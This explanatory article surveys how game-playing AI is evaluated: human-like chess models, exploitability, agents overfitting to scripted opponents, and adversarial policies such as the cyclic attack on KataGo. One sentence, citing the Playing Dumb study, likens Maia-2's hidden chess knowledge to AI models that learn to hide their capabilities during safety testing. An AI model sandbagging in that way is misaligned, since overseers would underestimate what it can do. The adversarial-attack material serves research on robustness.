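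Human errors depend on the position. A beginner may overlook an attack by a distant bishop but will rarely fail to take back a queen. Maia, a chess program from 2020, imitates such errors by predicting what a human would play. Its network has the same design as that of AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught chess program. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) notes that Maia, unlike AlphaZero, trained only on human games and doesn't search ahead. The original Maia used a separate network for each range of Elo ratings. Maia-2 (2024) is a single network that takes the players' ratings as an input, so it can predict different moves for a beginner and an expert in the same position.

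In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) introduced Maia-3 and compared all three versions of Maia on 884,049 positions from fast online games. They left out the first ten moves of each game, which are easy to memorise, and moves made with little time left. Maia predicted the human's exact move in 51.6% of positions, Maia-2 in 52.0% and Maia-3 in 57.1%. *Matilda* (2026), a paper on another human-like chess program, describes Maia-3 as the most accurate predictor of human moves at the time.

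Part of the improvement may come from extra information. Maia-3 is given the previous seven positions as well as the current one, while the older versions are given only the current one. Earlier moves can reveal a player's plan, and *Otter* (2026) suggests that such context matters. It describes a program that takes account of time and the history of the game. The program predicted 55.2% of moves, compared with 47.6% for a version given only the position. Otter and Maia-3 were tested on different games, so these figures don't show which program is better.

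No program could get close to 100% on this test. As *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) points out, even the same amateur doesn't always choose the same move in the same position.

A program that predicts human moves accurately can still play at the wrong strength. Suppose that 60% of players at some rating find the right move, and the other 40% split evenly among four blunders. A program that always plays the most likely move never blunders in this position. To blunder as often as the players do, it has to pick moves at random, weighted by their predicted probabilities.

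The chess model Maia-2 keeps at least some of its expert knowledge when it plays like a beginner. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) collected over a million positions where Maia-2 blunders at low rating settings but finds the best move at high ones. They trained simple classifiers to detect 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece, from the network's internal activity. The classifiers averaged about 96% accuracy, which hardly changed with the rating setting.

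The researchers then retrained only the network's last layer, which turns that activity into a move. Below a rating of 1200, Maia-2 then chose the best move in 82.8% of positions not used for training, up from 14.4%. Some of this gain must come from the training itself, since the new layers learned from the correct answers and did much worse on positions involving other concepts. But when the researchers trained the layer only on activity from the highest rating setting, most of the improvement carried over to the lower settings. This means the network still contained much of the information needed for the better move when Maia-2 played badly.

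A weak result in a game can come from a weak computer opponent or from a strong one on a low setting. Jiao and colleagues describe a similar difficulty in safety testing, where people may underestimate a model that has learned to hide what it can do.

### Gran Turismo Sophy

Sony AI, Sony's research division, used reinforcement learning to train Gran Turismo Sophy, a strong computer opponent for the racing series Gran Turismo. The program also had to learn racing etiquette, which expects drivers to leave room for a car beside them and not to ram the one in front. A program rewarded only for progress around the track could gain by pushing rivals off the road, so Sony AI added penalties for collisions.

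If such a penalty is too small, the program may still barge past other cars whenever that gains a place. If it is too large, the program may give way to anyone who drives at it, which players could exploit. It is also hard to write a rule for deciding who caused a collision, since even human race stewards disagree.

In July 2021, Sophy was faster than top human players when driving alone, but it lost to them in team races by 86 points to 70. After Sony AI improved the program, it won a rematch in October by 104 to 52.

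Sony first let the public race against Sophy in Gran Turismo 7 for a few weeks in early 2023, then added it permanently to the PlayStation 5 version that November. Sony released Sophy 3.0 in December 2025 as part of a paid expansion, the Power Pack.

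## Why beating a fixed opponent does not prove skill

A trick that beats a scripted opponent once will usually beat it again. A learning agent that plays millions of matches against one script has a good chance of finding such a trick. Its win record then looks like that of an agent that has learned the game, and the difference may show only when the opponent changes.

### Best responses and exploitability

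Rock-paper-scissors is a two-player zero-sum game, so one player gains exactly what the other loses. Suppose a win is worth 1 point, a loss −1 and a draw 0, and somebody plays rock 50% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 20%. The table shows how an opponent would do by making the same choice every round.

| Opponent's choice | Rounds won | Rounds lost | Average gain per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always rock | 20% | 30% | −0.1 |
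| Always paper | 50% | 20% | 0.3 |
| Always scissors | 30% | 50% | −0.2 |

Against a player who chooses rock 50% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 20%, always playing paper is the best response, meaning the policy that scores highest against that particular opponent. Anyone who knows the percentages can use it to win an average of 0.3 points a round.

Exploitability compares this worst result with the value of the game, v, which is the average score a player can guarantee whatever the opponent does. If u(π, σ) is the average score of policy π against policy σ, then

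exploitability(π) = v − min_σ u(π, σ)

The minimum is the score against the most damaging opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, v is 0 and the worst score of the 50-30-20 mix is −0.3, so its exploitability is 0.3. *Automatically Reinforcing a Game AI* (St-Pierre, Hoock and colleagues, 2016) uses the same definition for games in which one side has an advantage. If the rules make a player lose 0.1 points a round on average even with perfect play, v is −0.1, and a perfect player still has an exploitability of 0.

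Now suppose the opponent is a script that always plays rock.

| Policy | Average gain against the script | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| One third each of rock, paper and scissors | 0 | 0 |
| 50% rock, 30% paper, 20% scissors | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| One third rock, two thirds paper | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Always paper | 1 | 1 |

A player who always chooses paper wins every round against the script but would lose every round to one who always chooses scissors. No opponent can exploit a player who chooses each move at random with equal probability, but that player only breaks even on average against the script, which is easy to beat. In this game, a player can beat a weak opponent on average only by favouring some moves over others, which some other opponent could exploit. A perfect score against the script is therefore a sign that the player is easy to exploit.

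Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues (2023), in *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, measured both qualities in 43 programs, most of them simple rules or entries from competitions held in the early 2000s. The programs played matches of 1,000 rounds and could remember every earlier round. A program that always played rock lost by 610 points on average and by 1,000 to the opponent that beat it most heavily. Random play averaged 0. The whole group also averaged 0, because every point one program wins is a point another loses.

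The best program, Greenberg, won by 288 points on average and never lost to any of the others by more than about 4. It extends an earlier winner, Iocaine Powder, which predicts the opponent's next move in several ways, derives several strategies from each prediction, and plays the strategy that would have earned the most so far. One of its options is random guessing, which it can fall back on when an opponent predicts its other strategies. Lanctot and colleagues argue that neither the average result nor exploitability is enough alone. Always playing rock does badly on both measures, but random play would have scored perfectly if they had measured only exploitability.

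### When A beats B, B beats C and C beats A

Rock, paper and scissors beat each other in a circle, so none is the strongest. This is called non-transitive strength, and it also occurs in strategy games. An early attack may beat a player who spends everything on the economy, the economic player may outgrow one who builds heavy defences, and those defences may stop the early attack.

Testing every player against one opponent can then give the wrong ranking. Suppose the test opponent is the economic player. The early attacker beats it and the defender loses to it, so the attacker looks stronger, although the defender would beat the attacker. Elo ratings don't solve this. If the three play each other equally often and each pairing always has the same winner, they all end up with the same rating. Equal ratings imply even odds in every match, although every result is certain.

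Players of large games also differ in skill, and a grandmaster beats a beginner whichever openings they prefer. But a single score can't show how much of a win came from skill and how much from a favourable pairing.

### Poker programs that looked strong

In heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, two players each hold two private cards and can bet any number of their chips. The game has over 10^160 decision points, far too many for anyone to calculate an exact best response. Until 2016, researchers therefore judged programs for this game by their results against each other. In that year's Annual Computer Poker Competition, fewer than 2.4 big blinds per 100 hands separated the top three programs in any match. (The big blind is a compulsory bet that one player makes at the start of each hand.)

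All three programs relied on a simplified version of the game. Their designers grouped similar hands and allowed only a few bet sizes. The programs calculated a nearly unexploitable policy for the simplified game, then matched each real situation to the closest simplified one.

Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, built an opponent called local best response to find out how much programs lose because of such simplifications. It has access to the other program's policy, so after every action it can update the probability that the program holds each of the 1,326 possible pairs of cards. For example, suppose the program holds a strong hand 20% of the time and a weak one otherwise, and it bets with 90% of its strong hands and 30% of its weak ones. Out of 100 hands, it bets with 18 strong ones and 24 weak ones, so a bet raises the probability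 of a strong hand from 20% to 43%.

Local best response then compares its options. It assumes that nobody will bet again later in the hand, which gives calling a bet an expected gain of

chance of winning × chips in the pot − chance of losing × chips needed to call

If the program's hand beats only the weak hands in the example, it wins 57% of the time. With 300 chips in the pot and 100 needed to call, calling gains about 129 chips on average and folding gains nothing. The program makes a similar calculation for each possible raise, including the chance that the other program folds.

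This is a crude way to play because it looks only one action ahead. But it uses only legal actions, so a true best response must win at least as much. The table gives the highest loss that Lisý and Bowling measured for each program.

| Program | Big blinds lost per 100 hands |
|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2013 | 506 |
| Hyperborean 2014 | 479 |
| Slumbot 2016, second in the competition | 402 |
| Act1 2016, third in the competition | 330 |
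| Folding every hand | 75 |

Each program would lose over four times as much to its worst opponent as it would by folding every hand. The competition could not reveal this, probably because the leading programs made similar simplifications and none searched for the others' mistakes. Slumbot beat Act1 in the competition but lost more to local best response, so the competition ranking didn't match this measure of exploitability.

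Most of the programs' losses came from grouping the cards. Their responses to unfamiliar bets couldn't be the main cause, because local best response could win heavily with bets that their simplified games already included. Another program distinguished every hand but considered only four actions: folding, calling, betting the size of the pot and betting everything. Local best response won 240 big blinds per 100 hands against it when it could choose among 56 bet sizes in the last two rounds. Against opponents limited to the same four actions, the program's exploitability was just 9 big blinds per 100 hands, so a test that used only those actions would have made it look almost perfect.

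These figures don't predict how much a human would win against the program. Local best response could query the program for what it would do with every possible hand, whereas a person would have to work this out from play. Exploitability measures how much an opponent could win by exploiting the program's weaknesses, but gives little indication of how long the opponent would take to find them.

### Agents that learn one script

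Training against a script doesn't reward an agent for preparing for other opponents, because the reward depends only on how that script responds. St-Pierre and colleagues call the result overfitting. In their example, a developer accepts every change that improves a program's results against opponent X and ends up with a program that does very well against X but badly against Y. Reinforcement learning automatically makes millions of such changes.

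Nguyen, Driessens and Soemers (2026), in *For How Long Should We Be Punching?*, trained agents to play Street Fighter II: Special Champion Edition, a later edition of the game whose scripts a programmer reverse-engineered. Every agent played Ryu and trained for 10 million steps against the built-in AI, which also played Ryu. The reward depended on damage dealt, damage taken and winning. To test how often an agent should make a decision, the researchers had some agents choose a new action every 4 frames and others every 60 frames, or once a second. Other agents chose how long each action lasted, and some held their actions for random lengths of time.

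The agent that decided once a second won all 100 of its test games against Ryu. A person reacts about four times faster than that, and the built-in AI is faster still, but the AI's speed didn't help because its script had no effective counter to the agent's moves. The agents that chose their own timing tended to leave long gaps between decisions, whatever their health or distance from the opponent. They also kept repeating the same few actions. Nguyen and colleagues think that deciding rarely makes such a strategy easier to learn, with fewer decisions to get right.

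The researchers then tested the agents in 20 games against each of the game's other 11 characters. The averages in the table come from the agents' results against each character.

| Time between decisions | Wins against Ryu | Average wins against the others | Characters it never beat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 frames | 74% | 14% | 4 |
| 16 frames | 100% | 7% | 7 |
| 60 frames | 100% | 10% | 7 |
| Chosen by the agent, 4 to 32 frames | 100% | 22% | 4 |
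| Random, 4 to 8 frames | 79% | 7% | 7 |
| Random, 4 to 16 frames | 80% | 33% | 0 |

The three agents with perfect records against Ryu had widely different results against other characters, and the agent with the best average against unseen characters had won only 80% of its games against Ryu. Random timing may have kept that agent from relying on one exact sequence, but this is uncertain because the agent with random times of 4 to 8 frames did no better than the rest. With only 20 games per character, small differences mean little, but the drop from 100% to 0% against seven characters is much too large to be bad luck.

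Difficulty doesn't explain all of the results either. The agent that decided every 16 frames won 60% of its games against Bison, the hardest character, but only 5% against Guile, the easiest. It had probably learned a move that Bison's script handles badly. Agents trained from scratch against any single character could reach a 100% win rate against that character. When the researchers switched an agent's training opponent, the special move it used most changed too. The scripts seem to have different weaknesses, so learning to beat one doesn't help much against another.

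Robot air hockey gave an even clearer reversal. The organisers of the Robot Air Hockey Challenge 2023 supplied a simulated table with two robot arms and a ready-made opponent called the baseline. In *Learning to Play Air Hockey with Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Orsula (2024) trained one agent against the baseline alone and a second, with the same method and settings, against a changing pool of up to 25 opponents. The pool started with the baseline and gained a frozen copy of the second agent every 1,000 episodes.

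| Match | Average score |
|---|---|
| Baseline-trained agent against the baseline | 14.5 to 0.1 |
| Self-play agent against the baseline | 6.1 to 0.2 |
| Baseline-trained agent against the self-play agent | 0.7 to 14.3 |

The agent trained against the baseline did more than twice as well against it as the self-play agent did, but lost to the self-play agent by nearly 14 goals. Orsula had hoped that the learning method would prevent this. Both agents built an internal model of the game and practised on sequences that it generated, which might have exposed them to situations that the baseline never created. The result contradicted that hope, but it comes from a single pair of agents. Nobody trained an opponent to look for weaknesses in the self-play agent, so how exploitable it is remains unknown.

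A Pong agent that learned to beat one scripted opponent failed when a single rule in the script changed. In Pong, each player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. In *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models*, Neuwirth and Riley (2021) trained an agent against a script that always kept its paddle level with the ball. After about 6,000 rounds of training, the agent often reached the winning score of 21 points. They then tested it against a script that followed the ball only when the ball was coming towards the script's paddle, and moved randomly otherwise. The agent did no better than random moves against this script or against humans.

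Neuwirth and Riley suspect that the agent was using the opponent's paddle to locate the ball. The ball was only 2 pixels wide and hard to pick out in the agent's simplified view of the screen, while the paddle was large and always at the same height. The two scripts differ only while the ball is flying towards the agent, which is when the agent needs to know where the ball is. Another agent, trained with a ball 6 pixels wide, did well enough to play humans. Both facts fit the explanation, but hiding the paddle from the first agent would have been a more direct test.

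A scripted opponent can also defeat itself. In Pommerman, players lay bombs in a maze and try to be the last one standing. Some learning agents stayed out of danger and waited for their scripted rivals to blow themselves up. Such an agent wins, but it may never have learned to attack.

### TStarBot1 and the Cheater levels

Difficulty levels in a game don't necessarily provide different kinds of opponents. *TStarBots* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2018) presented two programs from the Chinese company Tencent that could beat StarCraft II's built-in AI at all ten levels, including the three Cheater levels. Both played as the Zerg race against Zerg on a single map. TStarBot1 used reinforcement learning to choose among 165 ready-made actions, such as constructing a particular building or attacking a particular area. TStarBot2 followed hand-written rules.

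TStarBot1 trained against a mixture of six difficulty levels, from the easiest to the hardest. Its better version won 81% of 200 games against level 10, and TStarBot2 won 90% of 100. TStarBot2 did at least as well as TStarBot1 against every level, yet TStarBot1 always won when they played each other. TStarBot1 tended to attack very early with zerglings, small soldiers that take few resources to make, and TStarBot2 had no hand-written rule for defending against that.

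Human players learned to defend against TStarBot1's early attacks. In an informal test against players from the Platinum and Diamond leagues, it won two games and lost nine. Sun and colleagues report that it lost consistently once a player had worked out that it preferred to attack early. The Insane opponent of 2010 had also been vulnerable to early attacks, so years of players' experience already suggested that they worked well against Blizzard's scripts, though not necessarily against people.

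Sun and colleagues blame a lack of variety in the training opponents, since the built-in AI's strategies are far more limited than those of humans. The higher levels give the script more money and information, but an agent can beat many of them with one plan if none of them can stop it. TStarBot1 also explored too little. The more advanced soldiers require a long series of earlier choices, which random experiments during training rarely complete. As long as the early attack kept winning, training did little to push the agent toward other strategies.

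### What the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge tested

The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC) is a set of 14 small battles in StarCraft II. Each learning agent controls one soldier and sees only what is around that soldier, and the team must defeat enemies that the game controls. Researchers have used SMAC widely to compare methods for training agents to cooperate, and many methods now win nearly every battle.

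Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022), in *SMACv2*, tested whether agents needed to see the battle. They trained blind agents that received only the time since the start and their own number in the team, so the agents could learn only which actions to take at each moment. In several battles, the blind teams won as often as teams that could see. In ten of the 14 battles, the blind agents learned a good policy with at least one of the two training methods tested.

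This was possible because each battle always began with the same soldiers in the same places and unfolded in almost the same way. A fixed sequence of actions could win, much as a memorised route can clear a level of Pac-Man. Agents that could see may have learned to respond to the enemy, but winning didn't prove it. SMACv2, the researchers' new version, changes the soldiers and starting positions in every battle, and blind agents no longer succeed. An optional setting also hides some enemies from all but the first agent to spot them, so teammates must infer where the danger is from each other's behaviour.

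The opponent was also simpler than researchers had believed. SMAC's creators wrote that the built-in AI controlled the enemy at the "very difficult" level. In *SMAClite*, Michalski, Christianos and Albrecht (2023) doubted this after seeing how simply the enemies behaved. They ran three of the battles with random agents and the same random numbers, changing only the difficulty level. The enemies behaved the same each time, and the agents' rewards matched to at least the tenth decimal place. Removing the built-in AI entirely made no difference either.

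The enemy soldiers followed a single order in the map file to advance to a certain point and attack anyone they met. The difficulty level had no effect in these battles. The agents were often outnumbered, so winning still took coordination, but it is a mistake to read their wins as victories over a very difficult computer opponent.

Michalski and colleagues also built a faster imitation of SMAC with the same soldiers and the same single order for the enemy. Agents trained in the imitation did better in the original game than they had at the start of training, but most scored much lower than they had in the imitation. In one battle, six strong soldiers hold a narrow passage against 24 weak ones. A team that scored 20.3 in the imitation scored 4.5 in the original, where the enemies were better at surrounding the defenders. Even small changes in how an opponent moves can greatly lower the score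 of an agent that has trained against only one version.

SMACv2 varies the battles but doesn't give the enemy new strategies. *SMAC-Hard* (Deng, 2024) introduced a version in which the enemy can use several scripts. According to *MARPO* (2025), the game can switch between them at random, and researchers can also let a learning team control the enemy. In Deng's tests, agents found it hard to transfer what they had learned to enemy strategies they had not trained against. *SLICR* (2026) goes further and uses frozen copies of separately trained teams as opponents. *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still calls the original SMAC a standard testbed, although it also uses SMACv2.

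### What scripted opponents are good for

Scripted opponents are useful at the start of training, when an agent can't yet beat stronger ones. TStarBot1 received a reward only at the end of each game, so it needed to win occasionally to learn what winning required. An agent that chose its actions at random won 13% of its games against the easiest level and none against any other. Without the easiest level, TStarBot1 might have trained for a very long time before winning a game.

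Fixed opponents also make progress easy to measure. TStarBot1 won at least 75% of its games against level 2 after about 60,000 training games, against level 6 after 1.6 million and against level 10 after 7 million. A human opponent would have improved or got tired during that time, and a self-play opponent would have changed along with the agent. Because a script stays the same, another laboratory can repeat the test years later and compare the results. Michalski and colleagues were able to discover that SMAC's difficulty setting did nothing only because the rest of their test was exactly repeatable.

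A loss to a simple script often tells you more than a win. An agent that can't beat an opponent with one order clearly has a problem, but one that wins may have learned to fight or just memorised a sequence. The same script can also show whether a change helped if the experiment changes only one thing, as in DeepMind's comparison of AlphaStar agents with and without a camera.

### Designing a better test

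The simplest correction is to keep some opponents out of training and use them only for the test. The Street Fighter II experiment needed only the other characters in the same game to do this. Researchers should choose opponents that behave differently, since the same attack may beat all ten levels of one script. They should also vary the starting conditions, because otherwise an agent can beat any sufficiently predictable opponent with a memorised sequence.

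Test opponents may still share habits with the training opponents. Lanctot and colleagues trained a neural network to predict the moves of 30 randomly chosen rock-paper-scissors programs, then tested it on matches between the remaining 13. It predicted 56% of moves correctly in those matches, compared with 69% in matches between programs it had trained on and 33% for guessing. Some of the learning carried over because programs by different people had enough in common. This helps an agent that will meet similar opponents later, but it also means that a test with unseen programs from the same competition may be easier than it seems.

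Researchers can also report an agent's worst result next to its average. Lanctot and colleagues combine the two by subtracting an agent's largest average loss from its average score. Greenberg gets 285 points on this measure, random play −9 and constant rock −1,610. The measure weights the two equally, but somebody who expects a determined opponent might give the worst result more weight.

The test should also allow opponents to play more than once. St-Pierre and colleagues took game programs that make some random choices and fixed the random numbers in advance, picking the set that won most often. This improved results against the original program with almost no extra computation, but the improved program always played the same way, so an opponent that could repeat games and learn did well against it. A program that drew from several sets of random numbers, with calculated probabilities,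 was much harder to exploit. Testing with one game per opponent would have missed this difference. Similarly, TStarBot1's first game against a human would have shown little about how it would play in the tenth.

Training against more varied opponents can make an agent more robust, as it did in air hockey, but training against copies of itself does not guarantee this. Lanctot and colleagues trained simple Q-learning agents for rock-paper-scissors in pairs of the same type. Agents that remembered only the previous round lost by an average of 995 points out of 1,000 to the program they did worst against among the 43. With a memory of ten rounds, the worst average loss fell to about 9, but the agents' average score was close to 0, so they had become hard to beat but had not learned to beat other programs.

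However varied the test opponents are, an agent's worst result against them gives only a lower bound on its exploitability. To check how large the gap is, Lanctot and colleagues trained eight new agents against each of the 43 programs. On average, a program's worst loss to another program in the group was only about three quarters of its worst loss to an agent trained against it.

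## Opponents trained to find weaknesses

The rock-paper-scissors programs that Lanctot and colleagues tested lost most heavily, on average, to agents that had trained only against them. Chess players looked for weaknesses in particular programs by hand long before researchers automated the search.

### Anti-computer tactics in chess

Chess programs of the 1990s looked a certain number of moves ahead and then estimated which side had the better position, using rough measures such as the number of pieces and the safety of the king. A threat that took longer to arrive usually had no effect on the program's choice, a problem called the horizon effect. For example, if a program looks 10 half-moves ahead (a half-move is one move by one side) and its opponent starts a plan that will win a piece after 16, the program can't detect the threat for another 6 half-moves, and by then it may have no defence.

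Players developed anti-computer tactics to exploit this limit. They built up small advantages slowly, for example by preparing a pawn to reach the far end of the board many moves later, and avoided short traps that a program would find within its horizon. They also tried to keep pieces on the board, because having more possible moves at each step shortens the horizon. A program that can examine a billion positions can search 5 half-moves in full if there are 35 options at each step, and 7 if exchanges have cut the options to 15. Real programs searched deeper because they skipped lines that couldn't change the result, but exchanges extended their search too.

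These tactics didn't always work. In his 1997 match against IBM's Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov chose unusual openings so that the program couldn't rely on its stored opening moves, but the plan backfired. He later wrote that the passive style hadn't suited him. The right tactics also depended on the type of program. Monte Carlo tree search samples continuations instead of checking them all, so it handles slow plans better but can miss a trap that depends on a single reply.

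### The players who beat OpenAI's Dota 2 bot

A program that learns by self-play can have gaps in its experience instead. In August 2017, OpenAI presented a bot that had learned one-on-one Dota 2 mainly through self-play. It beat Sumail, one of the best players of that format, 6–0, and he called it unbeatable. OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017), posted six days later, reports that visitors to a major tournament had meanwhile played more than 1,000 games against the bot, using any methods they liked, and had found three that beat it.

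One method used creeps, the computer-controlled soldiers that each side sends towards the enemy. A player could get newly arrived creeps to chase them and repeat this until dozens were following the player around the map, and the bot's tower eventually fell. Players could also buy two items that made them faster than the bot, kill it early and use the lead to kill it again. Some strong players killed it near the start by landing three to five spells in quick succession, which took a lot of skill and was closer to ordinary good play.

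A few days earlier, the professional Pajkatt had won a game by buying a magic wand, a healing item, unusually early. He drew the bot into a fight and then healed himself. The bot was generally very good at predicting who would win a fight, but it had never played anyone who had a wand so early. OpenAI added Pajkatt's choice of items to the bot's training. It thought similar fixes would stop the visitors' methods, but expected that a version for teams of five would need to handle strange situations it had never seen.

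The team version, OpenAI Five, was much harder to beat. OpenAI opened it to the public in April 2019, partly to look for exploits. The program won 7,215 competitive games and lost 42, according to PCGamesInsider.biz's *Over 99 per cent of players couldn’t beat OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot*. It didn't learn during the event, so teams could repeat whatever had worked before, according to WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena*. Even so, the first human win came only after about 459 games.

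### How to train an adversary

Reinforcement learning can search for exploits automatically. The attacker first freezes the victim, so that its policy no longer changes, and then lets a new agent play against it millions of times. A frozen victim is simply part of the new agent's environment, like the walls of a maze. If the game is in state s and the new agent takes action a, the next state s′ comes from

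b ~ π_victim(· | s), then s′ ~ T(s, a, b)

The victim's policy determines its action b, and the rules of the game, T, determine the result of both agents' actions. The new agent doesn't need to know the policy or the rules, because it can observe what happens after each of its actions. Its training is therefore an ordinary single-agent reinforcement learning problem, with a positive reward for beating the victim and a negative one for failing to.

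An adversarial policy is trained to beat a particular agent. The reward does not encourage good play against anyone else. The policy's results against that agent give a lower bound on how exploitable the agent is.

This attack is more realistic than some earlier ones. Researchers had shown that small changes to an image could make a neural network misclassify it, but an attacker can rarely edit another agent's input directly. An adversary in a game affects the victim only through its own legal actions.

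### Wrestlers, runners and goalkeepers

In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues tried the method on simulated humanoid robots. Other researchers had trained the victims by self-play for at least 680 million steps. Gleave and colleagues trained each adversary for 20 million steps, which took about eight hours on four processor cores. They trained five adversaries for each victim and kept the best.

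In one game, a runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. A blocker trained by self-play won 47% of the time, while an adversary trained to find the runner's weaknesses won 86%. The adversary lay on the ground in a contorted position the whole time, and the runner fell over without being touched. In a penalty shootout, the adversarial goalkeeper also stayed on the ground, and it beat the typical kicker more often than ordinary goalkeepers did. That result is less striking because even goalkeepers that moved at random or not at all won as much as 30% to 50% of the time.

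In sumo wrestling, an adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring instead of lying down, because a wrestler who falls loses. One victim fell over in 88% of matches while trying to tackle it. Against two other victims, kneeling adversaries won 62% and 45% of matches, less often than ordinary opponents did.

The researchers then hid the opponent's position from the runner by replacing that input with a fixed value. This should have made the runner's task harder if the adversary had been winning by getting in the way.

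| Blocker | Wins against the normal runner | Wins against the blinded runner |
|---|---|---|
| Trained by self-play | 47% | 78% |
| Adversary | 86% | 1% |

When the runner couldn't see its opponent, it did worse against an ordinary blocker but almost never lost to the adversary. This shows that the adversary won through what the runner observed. It had found particular positions that made the runner's network choose bad movements. Unusual behaviour alone wasn't enough, since blockers that moved at random or lay still won less than 1% of games against the normal runner.

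The attack worked less well when the wrestlers had four-legged bodies called ants. Gleave and colleagues suggest that an adversary has more power when it controls more of what the victim observes. An ant's joint positions took up 15 numbers in the victim's input, compared with 24 for a humanoid. This difference fits their explanation, but a four-legged body is presumably also harder to topple.

Further training gave the runner some protection. After it practised against the adversary, the adversary's win rate fell from 87% to about 10%, but the runner no longer played well against an ordinary blocker. Practising against both kinds of opponent avoided most of that damage. New adversaries trained against the improved runners then won at least as often as the original had, though they had to use a different method, tripping the runner by lying in its path.

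These victims were below human level, so greater skill might have removed the weakness. To test that, researchers needed a victim much better than any human.

### The passing attack on KataGo

In Go, players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. The game ends when both players pass, and whoever controls more of the board wins.

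KataGo is an open-source Go program that learned by self-play and combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, chose it because it was the strongest publicly available Go program. Researchers measure search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move. Without search, KataGo played at about the level of a weak professional. Wang and colleagues estimate that it became superhuman at around 128 visits, and that at 512 it was more than 600 Elo points above the world's top player.

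Their adversary started with random settings and a network that needed about a forty-eighth as much computation as KataGo's. It first played early versions of KataGo and moved on to a stronger one once it was winning often enough. During its search, the adversary used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could give that network any position but couldn't inspect the network's internal settings.

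The first adversary claimed one corner of the board and scattered a few stones through the area KataGo controlled. KataGo passed, the adversary passed too, and the game ended. Under the rules in use, KataGo got no points for territory that still had enemy stones in it, so the adversary's corner was enough to win. The adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo without search. Its training took the equivalent of about 20 days on one V100 graphics processor, or 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo.

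Some people objected that KataGo had lost only on a technicality. When humans finish a game, they agree which stones are dead and remove them before counting. The scattered stones had no chance of survival, so a human in KataGo's place might well have passed and won. On this view, KataGo had learned to play as humans do, and the researchers had scored it by different rules.

Wang and colleagues reply that they used the rules KataGo was set to play by. KataGo trained under many sets of rules, most often a version of these, and its network received the current rules as an input. KataGo has features that make it behave more like a human at the end of a game, but the researchers turned them off.

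The reply shows that KataGo did lose the game it was playing. In a sample of 250 games, the network predicted on average that it would win by about 135 points when it was one move from losing by 86. But the objection still limits what the attack shows about the rest of KataGo's play, because the mistake was about when to stop. An earlier version of KataGo, playing without search, lost every game to an opponent that placed stones at random and passed when passing would win.

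The weakness was also easy to remove. With 32 visits of search, KataGo no longer lost to the adversary. The researchers also wrote a rule that stopped KataGo from passing until passing could no longer affect the outcome, and the adversary then lost every game. But the rule created a new weakness. In a position called a seki, whoever moves first loses stones, so both players should leave it alone. In one example, the normal KataGo passed and won by 8.5 points, while the version with the rule had to play into the seki and lost by 25.5.

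### The cyclic attack

Wang and colleagues then trained a new adversary against the version of KataGo that couldn't pass early. This adversary won by capturing stones, so the argument about scoring didn't apply.

The adversary sets up a small group of stones and gets KataGo to surround it with a connected ring. The adversary then surrounds the ring and fills the remaining empty points next to it. KataGo could usually save the ring, for example by capturing some of the stones around it, but doesn't do so in time. The adversary captures the whole ring at once, which is enough to win the game.

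For most of the game, KataGo predicts with more than 99% confidence that it will win, and its prediction often changes only one move before the capture. More search reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. The table gives results against KataGo without the special rule on passing.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
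| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The adversary used only 600 visits in all these games. At 10 million visits, KataGo would take more than an hour per move even on powerful home hardware.

Training the cyclic adversary took about 2,220 GPU-days, which is 14% of the compute used to train KataGo and a hundred times the compute used for the passing attack. An earlier version, with half as much training, already won 94% of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits.

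The attack, trained only against KataGo, also worked on other Go programs, winning 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo. These win rates are low, but even the best humans would almost never beat either program at the level it was playing.

People were better than the adversary at transferring the attack to other programs. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and one of the researchers, learned it from the adversary's game records. Playing without computer help, he won 14 of 15 games against the top-ranked bot on a popular Go server. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose. In a game against KataGo with 100,000 visits, he placed the inner group by move 36 and surrounded the ring by move 122. KataGo resigned at move 210, when it was too late to save the stones. Other players later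 used the attack to beat several more programs.

Pelrine's wins show that the attack relies on a whole class of positions that KataGo misjudges, rather than on a secret sequence of moves. A person can understand what these positions have in common.

### Why the adversary loses to amateurs

The cyclic adversary beats KataGo, which would easily beat a human amateur, but human amateurs beat the cyclic adversary. Its strategy works only against an opponent that builds a ring and then neglects it. When an attempt fails, the adversary tends to lose almost the whole board, because it has used its moves on the trap. An amateur who sees that the ring is in danger can defend it and win easily.

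The adversary trained only against versions of KataGo, and it never had to beat a player who defended the ring properly. It also searches by predicting KataGo's moves, so its predictions are often wrong against other opponents.

An adversary can become so specialised against one version of a victim that it does worse against an earlier version. The passing adversary at first did well against two versions of KataGo, one from about a quarter of the way through its training and one from the end. As the adversary trained further against the later version, its win rate against the earlier one fell to about 22%. Agents trained against a script overfit in the same way, but here the researchers wanted the overfitting.

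### Attempts to defend KataGo

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the cyclic attack was under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of its 50 games against the new version of KataGo, which was using 32 visits. But after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary for another 1,155 GPU-days, it won 47% of games against the same version using 4,096 visits. It still captured a ring of stones, but in a slightly different way.

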